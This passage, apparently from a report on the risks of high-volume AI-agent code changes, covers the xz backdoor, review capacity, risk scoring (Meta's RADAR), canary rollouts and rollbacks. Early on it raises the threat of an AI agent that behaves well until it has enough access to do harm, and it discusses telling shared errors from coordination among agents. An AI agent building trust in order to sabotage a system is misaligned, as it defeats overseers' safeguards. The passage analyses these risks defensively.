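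2. Between April and June 2022, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to hand it over. These accounts were probably fakes. Collin was short of time and gave Tan a larger role.
3. By the end of 2022 Tan could add code directly. As The Intercept (2024) explains, this meant that nobody else had to approve it.
4. In February 2024 Tan added a hidden backdoor, which let an attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.
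5. On 28 March 2024 a developer, Andres Freund, discovered it. By then it had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux.

For about two years, a careful reviewer reading Tan's changes one by one could have found little to object to. Most of them did nothing to build the backdoor, but they earned Tan the right to add code without approval. A few did prepare for the backdoor. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. The improvement could have been innocent by itself, and the account looked suspicious only when it returned in 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the compromised release.

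A company that reduces review for agents with a clean record extends trust in much the same way. Tan needed about 14 months to gain direct access, but an agent that makes 100 changes a day would have 3,000 changes on its record within a month. A long clean record is good evidence that an agent rarely makes accidental errors, because such errors would have shown up at their usual rate. It does much less to rule out an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to do harm. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent building trust this way in order to damage a production system.

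When several agents make the same harmful change, a shared error is usually a much more likely explanation than a plot. If a dozen of the shop's agents add the same unsafe retry on one day, the team should check any messages between them. It can also give the same task to new copies of the model that can't contact each other or see the wiki, the code comments or earlier agents' notes. If the copies make the same mistake, the model or the wording of the task is enough to explain it. If they don't, the team can restore those sources one at a time to see which brings the mistake back.

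## Which changes need a person to read them?

A person who read every change that went live in a week might notice that a dozen agents had added the same unsafe retry. But agents now write more code than people have time to read, so companies have to choose which changes a person checks.

### How much can people read?

Suppose a reviewer at the shop can read an average of 10 changes a day. Changes arrive at random times, and some take longer to read than others. If an average of *a* changes arrive each day, the simplest mathematical model of such a queue predicts that a change spends an average of 1/(10 − *a*) days waiting and under review. That is half a day with 8 arrivals a day and two days with 9.5, so 19% more work makes the delay four times as long. With 10 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit, because the reviewer can never make up the time lost when the queue was empty.

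Real reviewers usually respond to a growing queue by reading less. At the company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues found that pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of the gap, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

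In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company with widespread access to AI tools.

| What reviewers experience | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull request that is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
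| A less thorough review than they wanted to give | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A description that lacks context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| An author who can't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Change descriptions have improved, which is plausible because AI writes them readily. Subtle errors are the bigger incident risk. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people normally view their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

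Using AI to review code doesn't seem to relieve the pressure. Most respondents who used it thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than other respondents, probably because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. These are all opinions from one company, and only about 9% of those invited answered the survey, so the results are better evidence of strain than of missed faults.

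### Do reviewers get used to agents?

Reviewers may also become less careful as they gain experience with agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in people's early reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

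But agents improved during those months, and it is reasonable to approve better code more often and comment on it less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they couldn't tell justified trust from carelessness.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, matching the share for people's pull requests. Both findings could be true if more changes get a human reader but each reader looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. That developer knows what the change is for but is hardly an independent reviewer.

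Some reviewers treat an agent's changes as if they needed no judgment. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coding system at WhatsApp. Some reviewers there approved the system's changes as routine edits with no effect, even when the description made clear that the changes would have one.

### Rare faults are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people look at thousands of images to find a few that matter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

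This could happen because people get worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that studies have consistently found that the main change is in how much evidence people demand. If nearly every bag is harmless, a doubtful shape is probably harmless too, so people let it pass.

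This habit is hard to break. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also made them raise more false alarms. The equivalent for code would be to plant known faults in the review queue. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better at detecting cancers than having two people read each image.

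Harmful changes are about as rare as cancers in screening. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) gives a rate of three or four cancers per thousand women screened.

But reading code differs from searching an image. A reviewer can spend an hour on a change, run it and question the author. Reviewers also look for common problems, such as confusing names and missing tests, which may keep them attentive. In several experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect was weaker or absent unless people learned after each image whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely find out so quickly, because a faulty change may cause no trouble for weeks.

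We therefore can't infer much about code from the 30% figure. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a reviewer who has approved 500 harmless changes in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. If so, showing people fewer and riskier changes would help by leaving more time for each change and making faults less rare among the changes they read.

### Scoring the risk of a change

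A company needs to estimate the risk of each change in advance to choose which ones a person should read. Meta started doing this because of code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it used to stop all changes. A freeze blocks thousands of harmless changes to prevent a few bad ones, so Meta built a model that gives each change a risk score, and blocks only the changes with the highest scores.

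*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The older one is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a change, such as how many files it touches, how well the author knows them, whether earlier changes to them caused incidents, and whether they belong to a critical service. The formula doesn't use the content of the code, so it might flag a change that only adds a comment to a file where earlier changes caused incidents. The newer version is a language model that takes the code itself as input. Meta trained it on past changes that did and didn't cause incidents.

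The researchers tested both versions on historical records. The table shows the share of serious incidents each version would have prevented by blocking the riskiest changes.

| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught at random | Caught by the regression | Caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

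In a more recent description of the score, Meta gives the example of catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. That is six times better than chance, but most flagged changes are still harmless. If two in a thousand changes cause an incident, 10,000 changes include 20 harmful ones. The 1,000 flagged changes would include 12 of those, so a reviewer would read about 82 harmless changes for every harmful one.

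Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, reports much more accurate predictions. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a model flagged as risky 78.8% of the changes that had caused an incident, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused one. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, 25 times Meta's rate for outages, so the two companies are probably counting different things. A flag is also more likely to be correct when harmful changes are common. At this accuracy, the model would still miss about 106 of the 500 harmful changes in every 10,000. Prime Video has not yet tried the model during a live event.

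A score can also help people decide where to look within a change. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two sections of each change that most influenced Meta's model. In 54% of cases, the highlights covered the lines that had caused the outage, while making up about a quarter of the changed lines. The highlights are a useful place to start reading, but a reviewer who read only those sections would miss the cause nearly half the time.

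### How Meta lets changes skip human review

Blocking the riskiest changes still leaves people to review the rest. Meta now also uses the score to find changes that nobody needs to read. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system that does this, called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a change.)

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. The amount of code in each change that people merged rose by 105.9%. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

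RADAR's rules depend on where a change comes from.

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | What RADAR checks on each change |
|---|---|---|
| A script that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | A person approves the script once | No risk score or AI review |
| A mass edit in which AI writes each change | Engineers approve its setup | Risk score and AI review |
| An agent following a runbook | 60-day record, daily cap and list of banned runbooks | Risk score and AI review |
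| A human author | Job role, experience and on-call duties | Risk score, AI review and a search for forbidden code or files |

A runbook is a standing set of instructions for one kind of job, such as deleting code that nothing uses any more. An agent's change under a runbook has to get through several steps before it can merge without a person:

1. **The runbook's record.** In the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, so that the record means something.
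2. **Fixed exclusions.** The change can't touch open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviews. Meta permanently bans some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.
3. **The risk score.** By default, only the safest 20% of changes qualify. For runbooks with a strong record, the safest 50% do.
4. **The AI reviewer.** A language model reads the code and sorts every edit into safe types, such as formatting and added tests, or signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. To pass, a change must have no signs of risk, and the model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
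5. **The daily cap.** Each runbook can merge only a limited number of changes a day, from 10 for a cautious start up to 2,000.
6. **A delay.** RADAR waits for a set period before merging, and a person can still reject the change during that time.

If a change fails a check, RADAR sends it to a human reviewer. The rules are stricter for changes written by people. By default, only the safest 5% can be merged at once and reviewed later. Further checks determine whether those changes can skip the later review as well. Each part of the company can adjust the thresholds. One has in effect turned off the risk score for agents' changes and relies heavily on the AI reviewer instead, which may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the change.

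RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It has reviewed up to 25,000 in a day. Engineers reverted its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and its changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

### Why RADAR's incident rate is so low

RADAR's impressive results don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR merges only changes that already look safe, and those would rarely cause incidents whoever reviewed them. Suppose deleting unused code causes an incident once in 25,000 changes and editing payment code causes one once in 500, regardless of how carefully anyone reviews them. If RADAR handles only the deletions and people handle only the payment code, RADAR's incident rate will be a fiftieth of theirs.

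The comparison also includes changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. These were about 38% of the changes it reviewed, and some of them may never have merged at all. If every incident and revert came from the 62% that RADAR did merge, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high. Their incident rate would then be roughly 1/31 of the rate for other changes, which is still very low, and their revert rate would be roughly half the rate for other changes.

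To find out whether human review would have helped, Meta could randomly assign half of the changes that pass all of RADAR's checks to human reviewers. This would work for measuring the effect on reverts, but incidents may be too rare. At one incident in 25,000 changes, two groups of 100,000 would have about four incidents each, and chance alone could easily produce two in one group and six in the other.

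Meta has some indirect evidence from its experts, who examined the incidents that RADAR's changes caused and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They had the benefit of hindsight, which usually makes faults look easier to spot, so this counts in RADAR's favour. But they were assessing their own company's system.

It is also unclear how far RADAR can safely expand. Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety stayed stable. But their figures combine all 535,290 changes, so a higher incident rate among the newly eligible changes might not be visible.

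The results are still valuable to a company that wants to free up its reviewers, because they show that many changes can merge without a human reading them and very rarely cause an incident. They give no reason to expect the same of the changes that RADAR rejects.

### Safe changes can cause most of the incidents

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month and 20 of them cause incidents. As in Meta's example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of the harmful ones. Agents then make ten times as many of the other, lower-risk changes, while the risk per change stays the same.

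| | Changes before | Incidents before | Changes after | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest changes | 1,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 12 |
| All other changes | 9,000 | 8 | 90,000 | 80 |

The lower-risk changes used to cause 40% of incidents, and now they cause 87%. If people read all the riskiest changes and caught every fault in them, the company would still have 80 incidents a month.

The company also has to decide which changes count as riskiest after this growth. If it keeps the same cut-off score, people still read 1,000 changes a month, but incidents from unread changes rise from 8 to 80. If it keeps sending people the riskiest 10%, they have to read 9,100 changes instead of 1,000, which brings back the queue that the score was supposed to shorten. RADAR's thresholds are also percentages, so the safest half still includes half of all changes, however many there are and however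 much harm they do in total.

### How much does a clean record prove?

RADAR's requirement of 60 days without an incident is sensible, but a clean record can be much weaker evidence than it sounds. A source that fails on 0.6% of its changes would still have a clean record after 500 changes about one time in 20, by the earlier formula (1 − *p*)^*n*.

By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the true failure rate after *n* changes with no failures could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 500 clean changes, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. If the source then makes 2,000 changes a day, the highest cap RADAR allows, a 0.6% failure rate would mean 12 incidents a day.

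This is the worst case that fits the record, not the most likely one. A runbook that only deletes unused code is probably much safer, and a source that caused an incident every two hours would soon lose its permission. But less extreme cases are quite likely when a company has many sources. If 100 runbooks each fail on 0.2% of their changes, about 37 of them will make their first 500 changes without an incident. If each of those 37 then made 2,000 changes a day, it would cause an average of four incidents a day.

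The number of changes in a runbook's record matters more than the number of days. A runbook that makes 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident has 600 clean changes, so its failure rate could be as high as 0.5%. At 10 changes a day, that rate would produce one incident every 20 days, which a team might accept. If Meta then raised the cap straight to 2,000 changes a day, the same rate would produce 10 incidents a day.

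Doubling the cap after every 60 days without an incident would be safer. The highest incident rate consistent with the latest record would then never exceed one every 10 days. But going from 10 changes a day to 2,000 would take eight doublings, or about 16 months. Few companies would wait that long, and going faster might be reasonable for changes that are easy to check.

The calculation also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. If a company switches the agent to a new model, or applies the runbook to a different kind of code, the old record becomes weaker evidence. Latent defects may also not show up in the record for months. Microsoft's July update to its email gateways would have had a perfect record after 60 days.

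### Where a person helps most

Much of what people do in review does little to prevent incidents. In one project at WhatsApp, AI produced 632 changes to replace unsafe uses of a library. According to Mao and colleagues, people accepted 252 as they were, revised 312 and abandoned 68. The revisions mostly fixed minor things such as formatting and names. Today's agents and automated tools can make most of those fixes.

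Who reviews a change also matters. For two kinds of repair at WhatsApp, a dedicated team reviewed the changes, and 83% and 87% of the AI's unedited changes merged. For a third kind, review requests went to the engineers who owned the code, and only 31% merged, because many engineers ignored the requests. The repairs differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that sending a change to a person does not guarantee that anyone reads it.

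People add more when they know about something the checks don't cover, as the shop's reviewer did about the limited number of connections. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions, such as whether a change has the right purpose and design. Their favourite way to make room for this was to have authors check their own work, often with AI, before asking a colleague to read it.

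He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of which code people no longer read. Otherwise, changes may go unread just because they arrived on a busy day. The evidence favours sending people the changes with the highest risk scores, along with changes from sources that have a short track record or have recently switched to a new model. Changes to permissions and shared settings also need human review, because their effects can appear far from where the change was made, as they did at Cloudflare.

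### What a score for one change leaves out

Even a perfect version of this list would not have protected the shop from the combination of a longer timeout and extra retries. Both changes affect payments, so a good risk score might send both to a person. But if different people read them, each would see only a sensible edit to one number.

The score has the same limitation. The inputs that Abreu and colleagues describe cover the change, its author, the files it touches and their history, but not the other changes about to go live. The training data doesn't show how changes combine either, because it links each incident to a single change. If the shop's engineers blamed the outage on the retries, a model trained on that record would treat the retry change as dangerous and the timeout change as safe.

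A team can add up the risk scores of its changes to estimate how many incidents to expect, but only if the scores are probabilities rather than rankings such as "the safest 20%". The sum leaves out harm that changes cause only in combination. It also doesn't show whether many low-scoring changes share one mistake and could all fail on the same day.

RADAR's daily caps and 60-day records cover more than one change at a time, but they apply to each runbook separately. Two runbooks could each make 2,000 changes to the same component in a day without either exceeding its cap.

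People used to fill some of this gap by reading most of what their team merged, but that is getting harder. One developer told Newman and colleagues that changes now come so fast that it is very difficult to know how they depend on each other. Another described a team with several open pull requests that all depended on one another, so nobody could tell what merging any one of them would do.

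## What can a gradual rollout detect?

A gradual rollout can catch a fault that no reviewer or risk model predicted, because it measures how a change affects real users. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases, a form of gradual rollout, can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen recommend canaries as protection in case AI-written code gets worse. Their company, CloudKitchens, already uses them for over 80% of service releases.

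Canaries are best at detecting large faults that appear quickly. Much of the cumulative risk comes from faults that are too small to measure in one canary or that appear only when changes combine.

### How a canary analysis works

The team compares a canary group, which gets the new version, with a control group, which keeps the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If the canary gets only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% if everyone gets the release at once.

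Comparing the whole system before and after a change is simpler but less reliable, because the time of day or the day of the week can affect the results more than the change does. Even two groups running at the same time can differ for unrelated reasons, since a program that has just started often runs more slowly than one that has been running for days. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, which describes a canary tool that Google built with Netflix, therefore suggests sending about 1% of traffic to the new version (the canary) and comparing it with a freshly started copy of the old version.

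The team also has to decide what to measure. Google recommends a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect problems users would notice. In its example, it prefers failed requests and response times to processor use, which can rise without hurting anyone. But a team that follows this advice won't use its canary to measure the growing processor use that Tran and colleagues found in AI-written code. An article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS submitted to NIST (AWS, 2021), includes processor and memory use among the measures that can stop a release. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, also recommends measuring how close a system is to full capacity.

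Software then compares the two groups. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes a default method that tests, for each measure, whether values tend to be higher in one group than in the other, and labels the canary "High", "Low" or "Pass". Spinnaker combines the labels into a score and suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 out of 100.

Comparing averages during a rollout can hide a severe slowdown that affects few users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and seeing a video. If 99 videos in 100 start a tenth of a second sooner and the other starts ten seconds later, the average hardly changes. The paper's method compares the full distribution of delays rather than just the average.

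The next choice is the soak time. AWS typically waits at least an hour after the first machine, 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group of regions. GitHub (2021) released a change to 2% and then 20% of its traffic, with five minutes between stages. A longer soak gives rare conditions more time to occur. If a fault needs a condition that occurs at random about once a week, a six-hour soak has a 3.5% chance of including it, and a five-day soak has a 51% chance. Google says performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so an overnight canary may miss them.

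AWS also waits for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 to a particular function. If a change breaks 3% of those requests, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 will fail. If it breaks one in 1,000, the chance is under 10%.

Finally, the system has to stop a bad release without waiting for a person, because at Amazon usually nobody is watching. An alarm on any of a team's services makes the system roll back all the deployments the team has in progress in that region, without working out which one caused the problem. This is a sensible response to two changes that fail only together, if the same team made both and neither has finished rolling out. Slack's *deploy safety* reports that automatic rollbacks kept the effect on customers below ten minutes in many cases.

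### How small a fault can a canary find?

Suppose 0.10% of the shop's requests normally fail, and a change raises this to 0.12%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when a change does no harm. A standard approximation gives the number of requests needed in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

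Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The formula gives about 431,000 requests. If the shop handles 100 requests a second and sends 1% to the canary and 1% to a fresh copy of the old version, each gets one request a second.

| Failure rate rises from 0.10% to | Requests needed in each group | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
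| 0.50% | 2,900 | 49 minutes |
| 0.20% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours |
| 0.12% | 431,000 | 5 days |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 19 days |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of requests needed, because the difference is squared in the formula. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says that a canary group is too small to detect subtle effects but large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes. Later stages include more users and can reveal smaller faults, but they also expose more people to those faults.

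Busy services collect enough requests for a test sooner. To collect 431,000 requests in a five-minute stage with 2% of its traffic, a service would need about 72,000 requests a second. Better statistics also help. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments*, a 2022 paper, shows that adjusting for known differences between devices shortens a canary test of video streaming. Even with such adjustments, a small company with little traffic needs more time than a large one to collect enough requests.

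### False alarms

A team that runs 1,000 of these checks a day on harmless changes will get about 50 false alarms. If two changes in 1,000 are harmful, as at Meta, even a canary that catches both will produce about 25 false alarms for every real one. Engineers may then start ignoring the alarms, as they did with OANDA's tests.

An agent could respond to an alarm by submitting the same change again, which would be reasonable if most alarms were false. But a canary with 80% power misses a real fault 20% of the time, so a faulty change submitted three times has a 49% chance of passing at least once. A team that lets agents retry automatically should therefore combine the data from all attempts instead of accepting the first pass.

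Adding measures creates more false alarms. With a dozen independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 46% of harmless changes would fail at least one. The team can make each test stricter, but stricter tests require more data. In the example, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the number of requests needed from 431,000 to about 938,000.

Checking the same measure repeatedly also raises the false-alarm rate. Most standard tests assume that a team checks the results once, after collecting all the data. If the team checks ten times as the data come in and stops at the first alarm, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 19%. Lindon and colleagues saw Netflix's developers do this because they wanted to stop bad releases early.

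A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each look so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, the test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay before videos started. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. However, Netflix has a lot of traffic, and a sequential test still needs many requests to detect a small fault.

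### Stripe's 1,100 rollbacks

Stripe (2023), the annual letter from founders Patrick and John Collison, reports 1,100 automatic rollbacks in 5,978 deployments to Stripe's core payment interfaces during 2022. The letter attributes the rollbacks to deployments that "failed to meet our acceptance criteria" but does not explain the criteria. Stripe also reports that these interfaces were available more than 99.999% of the time.

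Stripe's rollback rate of 18.4% shows that it could roll back often while staying reliable, but not how many faults its checks caught. The rollbacks may have stopped a large number of faulty releases before they did much damage, or many may have been false alarms. Four independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would reject 18.5% of harmless deployments.

It also describes a smaller operation than today's. a1engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* summarises the following year's letter, which reports about 400 deployments a day to Stripe's core services. Each went to one machine, then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic, while software monitored 55,000 metrics. A more recent Stripe job advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform*, mentions thousands of deployments a day across hundreds of services. The three counts probably cover different sets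 of services, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

With 55,000 measures, a 5% false-alarm rate on each would produce 2,750 false alarms for every harmless deployment, so Stripe must use much stricter limits. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% per deployment would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 5.5 million on each measure. At that rate, the shop would need about 2 million requests in each group to detect a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%.

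### When changes arrive faster than canaries finish

A six-hour soak allows four releases a day if the team tests one release at a time, as Google strongly advises. If 100 changes arrive each day, the team has to release them in batches of 25. If each change has a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance that a batch contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^25, or about 12%. Roughly every two days, a batch fails and holds up 24 changes that are probably harmless.

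At 1,000 changes a day, each batch contains 250 changes. The canary still protects users, but 71% of batches now fail it and are not released.

Many teams also avoid releasing at night and on weekends, when fewer engineers are available. AWS says many of its teams exclude Fridays too, but warns that restricting release times makes changes pile up. The backlog is manageable when the people writing the changes also take the weekend off. Agents might keep working, and at 100 changes a day, about 375 would accumulate between Thursday afternoon and Monday morning. If the team released them together, there would be an 85% chance that at least one would cause a failure.

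Amazon releases more often by letting each release enter the first stage as soon as the previous one leaves it. The release rate is then limited by the longest stage rather than the full four or five days of the rollout. But several versions are live at once, the kind of condition that exposed the Azure fault.

### Finding the bad change in a batch

When a batch of 25 changes fails, the team can look for the faulty change by bisection, which means repeatedly testing part of the batch to halve the number of possible causes. That number falls from 25 to about 13, then 7, 4, 2 and 1, so five tests are usually enough. Checking each change separately could take 25 tests.

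This is quick if the failure appears in an automated test that takes ten minutes. If it appears only on live traffic, five tests with six-hour soaks take 30 hours, during which another 125 changes arrive. The tests can also be wrong. If three of the five contain the fault and each has an 80% chance of detecting it, all three will detect it only about half the time.

Bisection also assumes that one change is responsible. Suppose the batch contains the shop's longer timeout as change 7 and its extra retries as change 20, and that the checkout fails only when both are present. One way to search is to test groups separately:

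1. Changes 1 to 13 pass, so the search moves to 14 to 25.
2. Changes 14 to 19 pass, so the search moves to 20 to 25.
3. Changes 20 to 22 pass, because the timeout change is not among them.
4. Changes 23 and 24 pass, which leaves only change 25.

The search identifies change 25 as the cause, but that change is unrelated to the failure. Testing it alone would reveal the mistake, because the test would pass.

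The other common method adds changes in the order they merged, testing 1 to 13, then 1 to 19, and so on. This search ends at change 20, the first point at which both changes are present. Removing the retries fixes the checkout, but the search would have ended at the timeout if the two had merged in the opposite order. Because the search identifies only the retries, the team may treat the timeout as safe and meet the same failure when another agent adds retries next month. To find out whether a failure requires more than one change, the team can apply the identified change alone to the version from before the batch and test it. If the test passes, some other change must also be involved.

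### What happens when canaries overlap

The team can avoid large batches by running many canaries at once. VirtusLab's *1000+ merges/week (Stripe scale)*, a vendor's guide, calculates that at 1,000 merges a week, even hourly deployment puts about 16 changes in each release. It recommends testing each change or small batch separately, and estimates that this would require 100 to 200 simultaneous canaries across different services. These rough planning figures show how far a busy company might have to depart from Google's advice.

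Overlapping canaries can hide each other's faults. Suppose the shop has 100 machines and 0.1% of requests normally fail. Change A is on five machines and doubles their failure rate to 0.2%. Change B is on another five and raises theirs to 2%. If the team compares A's machines with the other 95, A looks harmless and passes, because the five running B raise the average failure rate of the 95 to 0.2% as well.

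The team can leave B's machines out of the comparison, but this gets harder as the number of canaries grows. With 15 canaries on separate 5% groups, only a quarter of the machines still run the old version unchanged, and with 20 canaries none do.

Testing changes on separate groups of machines also prevents the team from seeing how they interact. If the longer timeout is on five machines and the extra retries are on another five, no checkout runs with both until the rollouts expand. Each canary could therefore pass even on an evening when the payment service is slow.

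If the team instead assigns each change to a random 5% of requests, about 0.25% of requests get any given pair of changes. At 100 requests a second, that is about 21,600 requests a day, enough to find a serious fault but not a subtle one. With 20 changes there are 190 pairs, and checking them all at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce nine or ten false alarms even if every pair were harmless.

Some changes also affect machines outside the canary group. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, warns that new components in old systems can change how the whole system behaves. If the canary machines keep retrying failed payments, the extra attempts can slow the payment service for every machine. Failures then rise in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a minimum share of requests that must succeed, so that the team notices when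 both groups get worse.

### Slow drift

Suppose each of 1,000 changes adds 0.01% to the shop's response time. Together they multiply it by 1.0001^1000, an increase of 10.5%. A response that took 200 milliseconds now takes 221.

No ordinary canary would detect one of these changes. If the standard deviation of response times is about equal to their mean, which is common, the canary would need roughly 1.6 billion requests in each group, which would take about 50 years at one request a second. Detecting the total increase would take only about 1,400 requests in each group, or 24 minutes at the same rate.

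Each canary compares a new version with the one just before it, which already includes all the earlier slowdowns. Lindon and colleagues report a strong concern that small performance losses will accumulate and make the service much worse for users. Their method also ends a test when any remaining difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has chosen. Releases could never finish without such a tolerance, but setting it at 1% of response time could let through 70 releases in a row that together double the response time.

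To detect cumulative effects, a team could compare the current version with a much older one, for example by keeping a few machines on the version from three months ago and sending them a random share of requests. This would reveal the combined effect of all the changes since then, including interactions between them, as long as the old machines don't share the affected settings or services.

To keep an old version usable, the team has to apply security fixes and keep it working with the current database and with other services that have changed since. Customers served by the old version also miss three months of improvements. The team can avoid this by sending the old version copies of live requests and discarding its answers, a technique Google describes for testing new versions. But Google also warns that copied traffic can interfere with systems that store information. A copied checkout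 request might charge a customer twice, so the shop would have to replace the real payment service with a stand-in and would learn less about payments.

Some of the slowdown may come from a useful feature, such as a new fraud check. If the rest comes from hundreds of tiny changes, bisection won't find a single cause, because the version halfway through will show about half the slowdown. Engineers instead have to measure where the program spends its time and decide which parts are worth making faster.

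A team doesn't need to run the old version all the time. At the shop's traffic, an hour a week would provide about 3,600 requests in each group. That is enough to detect a 10% slowdown, but detecting a 1% slowdown would take about 157,000. The hour should fall at a busy time, because lost spare capacity may not affect response times when the system is quiet.

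## When does undoing a change work?

A team that has found a fault can roll back, revert, switch off a feature flag, or fix forward, which means leaving the faulty change in place and writing another to repair it.

| Method | What it restores | How long it takes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The whole earlier version, without any of the good changes made since | Seconds if the old version is still running, otherwise a deployment | The old version can still read the data |
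| Revert | The current code minus one change | A new build, tests and a deployment | No later change depends on the one removed |
| Flag off | The earlier behaviour of one feature | Usually seconds | The flag already exists, and the old code behind it still works |
| Fixing forward | Nothing, because it replaces the faulty behaviour with new behaviour | However long it takes to understand the fault, plus a deployment | The team has found the real cause |

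Some teams run two complete copies of the system so they can roll back quickly, an arrangement called blue-green deployment. The old copy stays up for a set period after the new one takes over. During that period, one action sends all the traffic back, according to AWS's *re:Invent 2025*. Without a second copy, the team has to reinstall the old version. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* suggests replacing a third of the machines at a time to speed this up.

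A flag is quicker still, but paddo points out that adding one during an outage requires the deployment the team was trying to avoid. Flags matter most for mobile apps, which can't be rolled back because the new version is already on customers' phones.

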